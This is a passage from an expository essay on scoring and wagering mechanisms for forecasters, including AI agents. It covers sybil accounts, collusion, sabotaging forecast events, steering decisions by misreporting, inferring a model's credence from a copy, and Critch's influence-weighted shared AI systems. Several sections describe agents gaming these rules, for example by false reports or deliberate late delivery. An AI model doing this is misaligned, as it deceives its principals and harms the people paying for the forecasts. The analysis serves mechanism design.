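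Rules that count accounts instead of money fail the test. If A opens a second account, a sponsor who pays each forecaster separately for its score pays twice for the same forecast. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive rule, each account receives its score minus the plain average of all scores, so a second account makes A's bet with B a third larger. The table shows what A expects to receive under these rules if A believes and reports 0.8, B reports 0.4, and each point of Brier score is worth 100.

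| Rule | A has one account | A has two accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores, with A's wager of 100 split equally | 8 | 8 |
| No-arbitrage, with A's wager of 100 split equally | 8 | 5.3 |
| Kilgour and Gerchak's rule | 8 | 10.7 |
| Separate payments from a sponsor | 84 | 168 |

Under the no-arbitrage rule, splitting into two accounts lowers A's payoff by 2.7 whatever happens, because each account competes against an average that includes the other. Agents instead have an incentive to merge, since two agents who share a credence do better as one.

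The WALLA rule for language models has the opposite weakness in a large pool. It charges each account an amount that grows with the square of its wager, so splitting a wager between two accounts lowers the total charge. Suppose everyone else reports 0.4 and wagers 400 in total, the charge is 0.002 times the squared wager, and the benchmark is the average of the others' scores. With one account, A does best to wager 40 and expects to gain 3.2. If A splits the 40 between two accounts, it expects to gain 4.5. If each account wagers 34, A expects to gain 5.4, and its weight in the combined forecast rises from about 9 percent to about 15 percent. Splitting fails when B is the only opponent and wagers 40, because A's second account then makes up too much of the benchmark. To prevent splitting in a large pool, the operator would need to know who owns each account.

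### Collusion between forecasters

Suppose a sponsor pays A and B separately for their forecasts, at 100 per Brier point. If they compare notes and both report 0.6, they earn more in total than if they were honest:

| Reports | Total if the event happens | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 96 + 64 = 160 | 36 + 84 = 120 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 84 + 84 = 168 | 64 + 64 = 128 |

They gain 8 either way and can share it so that both come out ahead. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event allows such a guaranteed gain whenever the colluders disagree. Their best common report is the arithmetic mean of their credences under the Brier score and the geometric mean of their odds under the logarithmic score. Under the Brier score, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement,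 so colluders at 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as colluders at 0.4 and 0.6.

The colluders' profit comes from the sponsor when a sponsor pays for each forecast, and from the other bettors in a self-financed pool. If colluders A and B wager 100 each in a weighted-score pool and a third agent, D, wagers 200, the colluders' profit is 4 and D pays all of it, whatever D reports and whatever the outcome. In general, the profit is what the colluders would have taken from a sponsor, multiplied by outsiders' share of the wagers. In a large pool with equal wagers, a coalition therefore gains most in total when it holds half the money. Two agents who bet only with each other have no outsider to exploit, so a two-party scoring-rule bet is safe from this kind of collusion.

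Forecasters can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, submits the average in everyone's name, pays each forecaster as if it had submitted their own forecast, and keeps the difference. A company that hosts agents for many clients could do the same. The portal's profit is a larger version of the sure profit that a middle bettor can make in a wagering pool.

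Collusion also makes forecasters who disagree appear to agree, so the sponsor can no longer tell which of them is more accurate. Chun and Shachter note, as an exception, that a sponsor who uses the Brier score and wants only the average forecast still gets the right average.

They doubted that any strictly proper rule could prevent such collusion. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found one that does if no report is too close to 0 or 1. Under their rule, a coalition's reports affect its total payment only through their sum. Raising the sum increases the payment if the event happens and reduces it if it does not, so the coalition cannot gain in both cases. But with five agents and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, Freeman and colleagues estimate that the largest payment could be around 10 trillion units. Scaling all payments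 down would leave agents with almost no reason to be accurate in more ordinary cases. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) then constructed strictly proper rules that prevent this kind of collusion altogether.

A sponsor that can accept weaker incentives can use a simpler rule that pays each agent 1 if the agent put more than 50 percent on what happened, and nothing otherwise. A and B are on opposite sides of 50 percent, so exactly one of them wins. If they coordinate on the same side, together they get either 2 or nothing, so colluding doesn't guarantee a profit. But the rule gives A no reason to report 0.8 instead of 0.6. Freeman and colleagues strengthen the incentive by also paying everyone the score of the median report, and the rule remains safe from collusion.

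### Causing the event

An agent that can influence the event it is betting on can win more directly, by changing the outcome. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a company's internal market on whether a product launch will succeed may encourage sabotage. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) raise the milder possibility that employees will slack off at work to profit in a prediction market.

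Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it never rewards an action that harms the principal, the party that wants the forecast. With two outcomes, an agent must receive at least as much in the outcome the principal prefers as in the other, whatever the agent has reported.

The Brier score on its own fails this condition. Suppose the buyer in the delivery contract pays the supplier 100 times the Brier score of its forecast of on-time delivery. A supplier with a credence of 0.8 earns 84 on average if it reports honestly and does its best, but 100 for certain if it reports 0 and deliberately delivers late. The buyer can remove this incentive by adding a bonus for punctuality, which doesn't affect honesty because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. Any bonus above 20 is enough for this supplier. A supplier that is almost certain it will be late needs a bonus close to 100,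 so a rule that is safe for every credence must offer the full 100. The logarithmic score would need an unlimited bonus unless the buyer also restricted extreme reports.

Protecting against manipulation becomes expensive when many agents can influence the event, because each agent needs its own bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism may have to pay out on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without this protection.

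The contract that pays 95 for on-time delivery and nothing for late delivery already meets the condition on both sides. The supplier prefers to be on time, and so does the buyer, slightly, because it gets goods worth 100 for 95. A side bet could reverse the buyer's preference. Suppose the two also make an Even Odds bet with a maximum of 100, which pays the buyer 48 if the goods are late and costs it 32 if they are not. The buyer now gains 48 if delivery is late and loses 27 if it is on time, and it may be able to cause a delay by holding back an approval. To keep the buyer's incentives right, the pot of the side bet must not exceed 5, the amount a delay would otherwise cost the buyer. The danger is greater when the supplier is the pessimist, because it would then be betting on its own failure.

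Buyers often want a forecast of the delivery date and not just a yes or no. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a worker and a manager whose company rewards both according to how long a task takes and how long they said it would take. The worker can slow down but can't go faster than its best effort allows. If the company rewarded the manager for accuracy and the worker for finishing quickly compared with the forecast, the two could agree on a late date and the worker could slow down to hit it exactly.

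Bacon and colleagues work out when a payment scheme secures honest forecasts and best effort and leaves the pair nothing to gain by colluding. Both people's scores must be highest on average when the forecast is the mean completion time under best effort, and finishing later must never raise the worker's score or the pair's total. For a job that takes at most ten days, one scheme that satisfies these conditions pays each of them a fixed fee plus

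2xy − y² − 20x

where y is the forecast and x is the actual time, both in days. After a forecast of 6 days, each day of delay costs the worker 8 units.

This scheme assumes that the worker doesn't otherwise benefit from slowing down. A supplier that forecast 6 days but could earn 10 a day by moving its staff to another job would still deliver late, so its contract would need a steeper penalty.

### Forecasts that decide what happens

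An agent can also influence events through the forecast itself. Suppose a buyer asks a forecaster how likely each of two suppliers is to be on time, and hires the one with the higher forecast. The forecaster believes that the first has a 60 percent chance and the second a 5 percent chance. If it reports these beliefs, the buyer hires the first supplier, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. If it claims that the first supplier has no chance, the buyer hires the second, whose failure is easy to predict, and the forecaster expects 0.95. Nobody finds out that the claim about the first supplier was false, because that supplier never does the job.

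Hudson's proposed difference payment removes this gain if a second forecaster has the same information, because both would then expect a score of 0.95.

Another remedy is to leave the decision partly to chance. The buyer divides the payment for a forecast about each supplier by the probability of hiring that supplier, so if it hires the second with a probability of 5 percent, it multiplies the payment for that forecast by 20. The forecaster's expected payment then doesn't depend on these probabilities, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision. But the buyer must sometimes hire the supplier it thinks is worse.

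*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) uses this adjustment for groups whose members both forecast the effects of several projects and vote on which one to choose. A member who favours a project might distort its forecast to get that project approved, much as the owner of a language model might distort a forecast that a customer will act on. Monroe and Waggoner raise the rewards for accuracy until a member with a small stake would lose more by distorting its forecast than it could gain. They prove that, with two projects, the group's expected welfare approaches the best possible level as the total at stake grows relative to any one member's interest. The guarantee is weak when one member has a large share of the total interest, as A and B both do.

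### Wording and judging the event

Honest credences are of little use if the two agents have different events in mind. "On time" might mean that the goods have left the warehouse, reached the buyer or passed inspection, and it might be unclear whether delivering half of them by the deadline counts. If A drafts the clause, it can choose a wording that favours it and hope that B doesn't notice. In a bet with a pot of 100 at a price of 0.6, suppose each agent expects to gain 20. A loophole that raises A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points transfers 10 units of expected gain from B to A. No rule for setting the price can correct this, because each agent is reporting honestly on the event as it understands it.

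People who agree on the facts can still have an expensive dispute over what an ordinary word means. In 2025 Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction market, ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers, which several news outlets described as a suit. Bettors traded more than $200 million on the question. The market settled as "no" in July, which angered those who had bet on "yes".

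Polymarket refers such disputes to the holders of a digital token called UMA, who vote in proportion to the tokens they own. Splitting a holding among several accounts adds no votes, so the vote is sybil-proof. But a large holder can also bet on the market it is helping to judge, and may profit from voting for the wrong answer. Two agents with a contract face the same problem if one side's records decide whether a delivery was late.

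The agents can agree beforehand on a source of evidence, an exact deadline and a judge with nothing at stake. They also need a rule for cases that the wording doesn't cover. If the rule is to return both stakes, the losing side has a reason to claim that the terms were unclear. For example, if agent A is about to lose a stake of 60, even a one in ten chance of cancelling the bet is worth 6 to it. If A had to pay a fee of 7 whenever the judge rejected its claim, it would pay 6.3 on average for a claim this weak, which is more than the claim is worth. A strong claim would still be worth making.

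### Reading a credence from a copy

People can usually keep their credences secret, but a language model's owner may not be able to hide the model's credence. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* points out that the forecasts of a model with fixed weights depend only on its input, meaning the question and any private context. If A runs on a model that B can also use, B can ask a copy the same question and estimate A's credence from the answer.

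How much this helps B depends on the rule. Suppose the agents bet at the average of their reports and stake as much as their 100 units allow. If both are honest, B expects to gain 33.3. If B learns from the copy that A's credence is 0.8, it can report just under 0.8, so that A stakes 100 against B's 25. B then expects to gain almost 50, and A expects to gain almost nothing. Without the copy, B would risk overshooting A's credence and losing the deal. Under Even Odds, knowing A's credence doesn't help B choose a report, because honesty is best whatever A reports.

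A copy also lets B search for favourable bets. B can test the copy on a thousand events and offer bets only on those where it thinks the copy is badly wrong. It can also test ten wordings of one event and propose the one the copy gives the highest probability. The first strategy is a form of betting on private information, and truthful rules don't prevent either one. B could also look for inconsistent answers that allow a Dutch book.

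The same method can discourage A from lying. If A claims a credence of 0.5 and the copy gives 0.8, B has a reason to doubt the claim. But the difference doesn't prove that A lied, because A may have private documents, recent messages from a carrier or instructions from its owner that the copy hasn't seen. Private context therefore makes A's credence harder for B to infer, and also gives A an excuse when its report looks false.

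### Sealed reports and fixed stakes

Two agents can seal their reports so that each commits to its own before seeing the other's, for example by sending both to an escrow service that opens them at once. This stops an agent from waiting for the other's figure and then reporting one just above or below it. It does not stop an agent that has already worked out the figure from a copy, so sealing works best together with a truthful rule.

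A sealed report may not stay secret after the bet. Cummings and colleagues point out that if all payments sum to zero, the other participants can add up their own payments to work out exactly what the remaining agent won or lost. With two agents, each can then work out the other's report. If B reported 0.4 under Even Odds with a maximum of 100 and had to pay 32, then A must have reported 0.8. A's owner might not mind in a single bet, but if A's owner is a supplier and B's owner is a buyer, the buyer could use the figure in their next negotiation.

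Stakes can reveal credences even before the outcome is known. A Kelly bettor that stakes half its money at a price of 0.6 must have a credence of 0.8. Cummings and colleagues estimate how much expected gains fall if their private version of weighted-score wagering hides the stakes as well as the reports. For ten agents with wagers between 10 and 100, at the moderate level of privacy described earlier, their formula gives less than 1 percent of the usual expected gains, compared with 63 percent when only the reports are hidden.

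Fixing the stakes before either agent states a credence avoids this leak, and it also prevents an agent from slightly misreporting its credence and then asking for a larger bet. If the price is fixed too, each agent just accepts or refuses, which reveals only whether its credence is above or below that price. But neither agent should choose the price. If B could consult a copy of A first, B would offer a price of 0.79, and A would accept a bet that left nearly all the expected gain to B.

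## Long-running agreements in which influence follows predictive success

A bet or a delivery contract ends once the parties know the outcome, but some agreements last much longer. Two companies might build one AI system that buys, schedules and negotiates for both of them for years, or a couple might buy a household robot. The parties have different aims and beliefs, and when their wishes conflict, the system has to favour one side or find a compromise. Since the parties can't write a clause for every future disagreement, they can instead agree on how much weight the system gives each of them.

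### Why fixed weights fail

The best-known way to combine several people's aims is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. It comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Pivato and Tchouante (2024) describe it, the theorem concerns a planner acting for people who all maximise expected utility. If the planner also maximises expected utility, and always respects preferences that everyone shares, then the planner must be maximising a weighted sum of the people's utilities. Two parties sharing an AI system could agree on a weight for each of them, and the system would always choose the option with the highest weighted total.

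Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts how Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails when beliefs differ. Two people can then prefer the same plan for incompatible reasons, which Mongin called spurious unanimity.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that can give either of them a whole cake or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will see a green one.

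With equal weights, the robot halves the cake, and Alice and Bob each get 20. Both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27.

No fixed pair of weights that add up to 1 can produce this result. Whatever the colour, the robot gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below 1/3, halves the cake if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if it is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but at least one of Alice and Bob would still expect 20 at most.

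### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch's solution is to let the weights change. A policy is a complete plan of what the system will do after any series of observations. Critch proves that a policy is efficient exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ for which the system always chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁ × V₁ + w₂ × P₂ × V₂

V₁ is the utility party 1 would expect from the action under its own beliefs. P₁ is the probability party 1 originally gave to everything the system has observed so far, given the system's own actions. V₂ and P₂ are the same quantities for party 2. Each party's current weight is therefore its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the observations, which measures how well it predicted them.

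In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are 0.5 each and the robot sees red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which are 90 and 10 percent of the total. With those percentages as weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, halving it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the parties had the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ would always be equal, so the ratio of the weights would never change and the rule would be Harsanyi's.

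The proof begins by letting the system choose between policies by lottery before it starts. If it can deliver two pairs of expected utilities, it can then also deliver any mixture of them. This makes the set of possible pairs convex, so every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum

w₁ × party 1's expected utility + w₂ × party 2's expected utility

where each party uses its own beliefs.

The weighted sum above is also the expected utility of a hypothetical single decision maker who believes that a hidden coin toss has settled both how the world works and which goals are right. This decision maker thinks party 1 is correct about both with probability w₁, and party 2 with probability w₂. An efficient policy is therefore the best policy for this decision maker, who never sees the coin but can learn about it from what happens. After each observation, the decision maker applies Bayes' rule,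 multiplying the probability that each party is correct by the probability that party gave to the observation. These products are the weights in the theorem.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) also draw a lesson about contracts from the result. Alice and Bob may never make a decision that depends on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, but once they bet $100 on it, the person holding the money needs to find out. Critch and Russell argue that if people with different beliefs try to make a contract efficient, any such contract will tend to settle bets of this kind, and that writing the bets openly into contracts might make them more attractive.

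Economists had already derived the same formula from a consistency requirement. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, requires a society's ranking of its options after an event to agree with its earlier ranking of plans for that event. If the society ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, each person's new weight must be proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the event.

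### What A and B would get

If A and B start with equal weights, A gives an event probability 0.8 and B gives it 0.4, then their weights after the event happens are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 2/3 and 1/3 of the total. If the event does not happen, A has 1/4 and B has 3/4. Two Kelly bettors who started with 100 units each would end up with the same shares of their combined money, because their wealth also follows Bayes' rule.

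An agent's share of the money depends on its utility function as well as its weight. The table shows how a system with these weights would divide A's and B's combined 200 units once the outcome was known.

| A and B are both | Event happens: A and B get | It does not: A and B get | Rule that gives the same bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 200 and 0 | 0 and 200 | Pari-mutuel consensus |
| Kelly bettors | 133.3 and 66.7 | 50 and 150 | Kelly market |
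| Exponential-utility agents, tolerance 100 | 134.7 and 65.3 | 45.1 and 154.9 | Nash bargaining |

The system gives all the money to the agent with the larger weight if the agents are risk-neutral, and divides it between them if they are risk-averse.

### Would a party choose to bet its influence?

Abram Demski, who had argued that Kelly betting makes sense only for someone with logarithmic utility, found this match puzzling. The parties' weights change as if they were making Kelly bets with their influence over the system. A party acting for itself would choose those bets if its utility were logarithmic in its weight, but usually it isn't. In the cake example, Alice gets half the cake at any weight between 1/3 and 2/3. If her weight is 0.5, she has no reason to care about a bet that could move it to 0.4 or 0.6. She does have reason to care about one that could take it below 1/3 or above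 2/3, but the Kelly formula ignores these thresholds.

Demski concluded that the bets make sense from the group's point of view. He called them altruistic because the parties exchange influence this way to keep the system efficient.

A commenter replied that self-interest is enough to explain them. If half a cake were worth more than 20, Alice and Bob would both still prefer the bet on the colour until the value of half a cake reached 27. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the robot also switches from giving one of them the whole cake to halving it at exactly 27, so it carries out the bet only when both would want it for selfish reasons. The commenter added that the weight Bob keeps after losing reflects how bad an outcome he was willing to risk in a case he thought unlikely, and that it is not a benefit in itself, as leftover money would be. Many changes in weight affect no decision and do no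 harm.

Demski conceded that he had been confused, since neither party has a selfish reason to object to a change that benefits both. He still wanted to know whether the Kelly rule could be derived directly from such trades, without first assuming that the whole policy is efficient. The difference matters in practice because Alice and Bob can each have a selfish reason to sign the whole agreement, even if each would refuse some of its changes in weight when offered them separately.

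Another commenter suggested imagining that all possible futures really happen, and that each party cares about each future in proportion to how probable it thinks that future is. The parties then trade influence between futures. A gives up influence in the futures where the event does not happen, which A cares little about, in exchange for more influence in the futures where the event does happen.

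If all bettors stake the same fraction of the Kelly amount, the price is the same as with full Kelly bets, which raised the question of whether Kelly betting was special. Demski answered that the bettors' wealth would change too little to match Bayes' rule. For example, if A and B made half-Kelly bets, they would hold 58 and 42 percent of the money after the event instead of 67 and 33. A system that used the half-Kelly shares as weights would make later decisions inefficiently.

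### Losing one's say

The weights can become very unequal over time. If the event happens in four of the first ten similar rounds, as B would expect, A's weight falls from 50 percent to 2.1 percent. If it happens in eight of the first twenty, A is left with 0.05 percent. A loses influence over everything the system does, including matters unrelated to the forecasts it got wrong.

Influence also follows predictive success in economic models. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that in any efficient allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine whose share of the economy vanishes in the long run. This result can fail if people can't trade on every uncertain outcome.

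In an earlier post, *Complete Class*, Demski compared Critch's rule with futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal for a government that would "vote on values, but bet beliefs". Under futarchy, people who bet badly lose money but keep an equal vote on the government's goals. Under Critch's rule they lose the vote as well, which Demski called "rather harsh". He expected people to avoid betting away their whole share, and the winners to want to look after anyone who did.

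The parties could write such protection into the agreement, but it would reduce their expected gains. If A and B are risk-neutral and each insists on keeping at least 50 of its 100 units, they can bet only 50 against 50, and their total expected gain falls from 80 to 40.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, by Desai, Critch and Russell, tests the rule in a simulated world where a program crosses a frozen lake towards one of two goals. Party 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five slips in another direction. In one run where every move worked, the program headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each successful move cut party 2's weight relative to party 1's by a fifth, so by then that relative weight had fallen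 to about a sixth of its starting value.

In another run, moves could slip, and the first one did. Party 1 had given this a probability of zero, so it lost all its weight and could never regain any. A party that cares about its future influence should therefore be very reluctant to give anything a probability of zero.

Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate how much the losing side would expect to gain from the program. In the first run, party 2's expectations stayed high until the program turned, then fell sharply. In the second, party 1 knew straight after the slip that the program would never reach its goal. Parties in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

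Critch and Russell therefore also require the parties to still be willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled. Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob would want to back out. If he could insist on half, and Alice could do the same when the cake was green, they would be back to 20 each.

A weaker right to leave would reduce their expected payoffs by less. Suppose either of them could leave after seeing the colour, but before the robot acts, and get something worth 10 elsewhere. To keep Bob in the agreement when the cake is red, the robot could toss a coin to decide whether to give Alice the whole cake or halve it. Bob would then expect 10 and Alice 25. If the robot did the same with the roles swapped when the cake was green, each would expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 before seeing the colour. This is less than 27 but more than the 20 each would get if the robot always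 halved the cake.

Hayashi argues that there should be an ethical reason to honour such agreements as well as a practical one. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother with a single treat tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets it. Benjamin loses, reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving his sister the treat, and demands another toss. She refuses, telling him "You had your chance!" If she always gave him a second toss when he lost, his chance of getting the treat would be 3/4 from the start, which she would not have considered fair.

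Hayashi shows that if a society cares about equality and wants to stay consistent, it must consider what people could have gained in cases that did not occur. The more a person stood to gain in those cases, the less weight they get now. By this standard, Bob has a weak claim to compensation when the cake is red, because he would have had all of a green cake.

A society could also refuse to count some unanimous preferences. In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato asks a planner to respect only shared preferences that remain stable in the long run as people learn more. He proves that the planner must then be a utilitarian. Alice and Bob's shared preference for the cake bet would not count, because they stop agreeing about it as soon as they see the colour.

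### Starting weights and honest beliefs

Critch's theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Even a system that ignores party 2 completely is efficient, because any change would make party 1 worse off. The parties must therefore bargain over the weights, for example by Nash's rule. They can't just agree on equal weights, because measuring one party's utility in units a tenth of the size would give that party ten times as much influence.

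The exact weights sometimes make little difference. For example, Alice and Bob get the same colour bet with any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 (about 0.18 and 0.82). Critch points out that several policies may be equally good under the same weights, and that some may leave one party worse off than it would be without an agreement. So the parties must also choose among these policies.

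*Geometric UDT*, a 2025 post by Demski, uses Nash bargaining to set weights for competing hypotheses about what people value, so that the system can't completely ignore any of them.

The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If Alice knows Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should want to learn it before fixing the policy. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* likewise treats weight as something agents can give each other in place of money.

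Finally, the parties may lie about their beliefs. Suppose Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely, while Bob is honest and the starting weights are equal. If the robot sees red, Alice's share of the weight rises to 83 percent and she still gets the whole cake. If it sees green, her share falls only to 36 percent, which is enough for half the cake. Alice now expects, by her real credence, 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get if the robot always halved the cake. If he also claims that the colors are equally likely, the weights never change and each of them gets 20.

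A and B both have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. If both have logarithmic utility, the shared system gives them the Kelly market bet, in which A gains by understating its credence. In a long-running agreement, a party can also gain by stating forecasts more cautious than its beliefs, because it then loses less influence if it is wrong. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems his theorem leaves open.

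## Whether both sides really gain, and what counts as fair

A side bet creates no money, so A and B cannot both be right about what they stand to gain. Under Even Odds with a maximum of 100, each expects to gain 16 by its own credence, for a total of 32, only because they use different probabilities. If the event's real probability is 0.8, A gains 16 on average and B loses 16, and the reverse is true if it is 0.4. At 0.6, both break even on average.

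A bet can make both agents worse off if they dislike risk. When two Kelly bettors with 100 each make a bet in which A stakes 50 against B's 33.3, both benefit by their own credences. But if both gave the event A is betting on a probability of 0.6, A would pay up to 9.9 to get out of the bet and B would pay up to 7.8.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Economists normally count a deal as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, makes an exception for spurious unanimity, in which people agree for incompatible reasons. In his example, an international organisation offers to build a poor country a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some inhabitants want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because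 they expect too little traffic to disturb it. Mongin argues that the organisation should give this agreement no weight because the reasons behind it conflict, but that this is not a reason to oppose the bridge either.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two mathematically identical exchanges. In one, Alice prefers apples to bananas, Bob prefers bananas, and they swap. In the other, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar each. Nobody has grounds to talk Alice out of the swap, because tastes can't be wrong. Ann and Bill, by contrast, bet only because they hold incompatible beliefs about the world.

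One reply is that people may act on their own beliefs just as they act on their own tastes. Some decision theorists go further and treat a credence as part of a mathematical description of someone's choices, so that a difference in credence is no more a mistake than a difference in taste. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent, but point out that people ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other's, which they rarely do with tastes. They think the reply fails altogether for institutions that manage other people's money. A pension fund could hardly justify a poor return by saying that it had chosen to be optimistic on its members' behalf. An AI agent betting its owner's money is in a similar position, since the owner may not share the credence behind the bet or even know what it is.

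### Two tests of a deal

Gilboa and colleagues propose a no-betting test with two parts. Everyone the deal affects must prefer it by their own beliefs, and there must be some single belief that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it. Nobody has to actually hold that belief.

The side bet fails because, at a shared credence q, A expects (q − p) × T and B expects (p − q) × T, which can't both be positive. The supplier's contract, which pays 95 for on-time delivery, passes. The supplier expects 95q − 70, which is positive when q is above about 0.74, and the buyer expects 5q, so both would sign at any shared credence above that threshold, including the supplier's own 0.8.

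An outsider can apply this test without knowing what the parties believe. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking the parties to a large financial deal to produce one belief under which none of them loses. The operator of a platform for AI agents could ask for the same thing.

The test is lenient, though. Suppose the supplier and the buyer add a side bet on the delivery date, with the supplier staking 18 against the buyer's 12. At a shared credence of 0.71, both still gain from the whole package, so it passes. They could hide any bet with a pot below 35 this way at the same price of 0.6. The earlier limit of 5, which stops the buyer from wanting a delay, is much stricter.

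A deal can also pass the test because of an outcome that neither party believes in. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, a joint venture pays 3 to Abigail alone in one outcome, 3 to Bart alone in another and 4 to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first outcome and Bart of the second, but the venture passes because both would gain if all three were equally likely. Gilboa and colleagues allow a belief that neither party holds because, when two people contradict each other, both may be wrong. They concede that the possible outcomes must then be chosen carefully, since adding one in which everybody prospers could let almost any bet pass.

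*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes another test, which avoids this problem by considering only beliefs between those of the parties. For A and B, that means every probability from 0.4 to 0.8. A planner adds up everyone's gains at each probability. If the total is negative at all of them, the deal is worse than no deal.

One example is a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90 percent sure that it was natural, and Wilson was 90 percent sure that it was not. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, so they agreed that the winner of the $100 bet would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the replacement.

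| Deal | Shared credences at which both gain | Joint gain at credences from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Side bet, risk-neutral agents | None | Zero throughout |
| The same bet with a fee of 1 | None | −1 throughout |
| Side bet, Kelly bettors | None | Negative throughout |
| Supplier's contract | Above 0.74 | From −30 to +10 |

The tests lead to different conclusions. Under the no-betting test, the side bet is not an improvement, but neither is calling it off, since A and B both want to bet. Under Brunnermeier and colleagues' test, the Kelly bettors should not have bet. Their test gives no answer on the supplier's contract, because the job is worth doing at 0.8 and wasteful at 0.4. In such cases they advise leaving the parties alone. They also use the test only when the planner has evidence that beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence.

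Both tests assume that agents can assign a probability to every outcome. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that a test requiring one shared probability may be too narrow for agents that do not assign probabilities in this way.

### Why an offer to bet is evidence

So far A and B have kept their credences after learning that they disagree. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start with the same prior (their probabilities before seeing any evidence) must have equal credences once those credences are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

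For example, suppose A and B both start out thinking that every level of reliability is equally likely for a carrier. A watches three deliveries, all on time, and raises its credence that the next will be on time to 4/5. B watches three others, one of which is on time, and arrives at 2/5. If each knows that the other saw three deliveries, each can work out from the other's credence how many were on time. Together they saw four on-time deliveries out of six, so both move to 5/8 and have nothing to bet on. If neither knew how many deliveries the other had seen, one exchange might not be enough, but Aumann's result implies that they would keep revising and announcing new credences until they agreed.

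The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between A and B, which leaves open several possibilities for what A has seen. A's credence must be 0.8 in each of them, or the 0.8 would not be common knowledge. The prior's probability for the event, given the common knowledge, is an average over these possibilities, so it is also 0.8. The same argument with B's evidence gives 0.4, but one prior can't assign the same event two probabilities from the same information.

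Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely cases, where the event happens in cases 1 and 4. One person learns only whether the case is among the first two or the last two. The other learns only whether it is case 4. In case 1 their credences are 1/2 and 1/3, and each can work out the other's credence, but neither has a reason to change their own. If the second person announces 1/3, though, everyone can rule out case 4. If the first person then repeats 1/2, everyone can also rule out case 3, and the second person moves to 1/2.

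*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) considers traders who dislike risk, have already made every trade they wanted, and then receive private news. If they agree about how to interpret news, and it is common knowledge that all of them accept a proposed trade, the trade cannot make any of them better off. This holds even if they began with different credences. A and B could therefore bet once on their original disagreement, but private news would not lead them to bet again.

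One of Milgrom and Stokey's examples has five possible situations and two traders, here called Ruth and Sam. Each gets only partial information about which situation they are in.

| Situation | How often it arises | Probability of the event | Ruth knows it is | Sam knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.80 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.25 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
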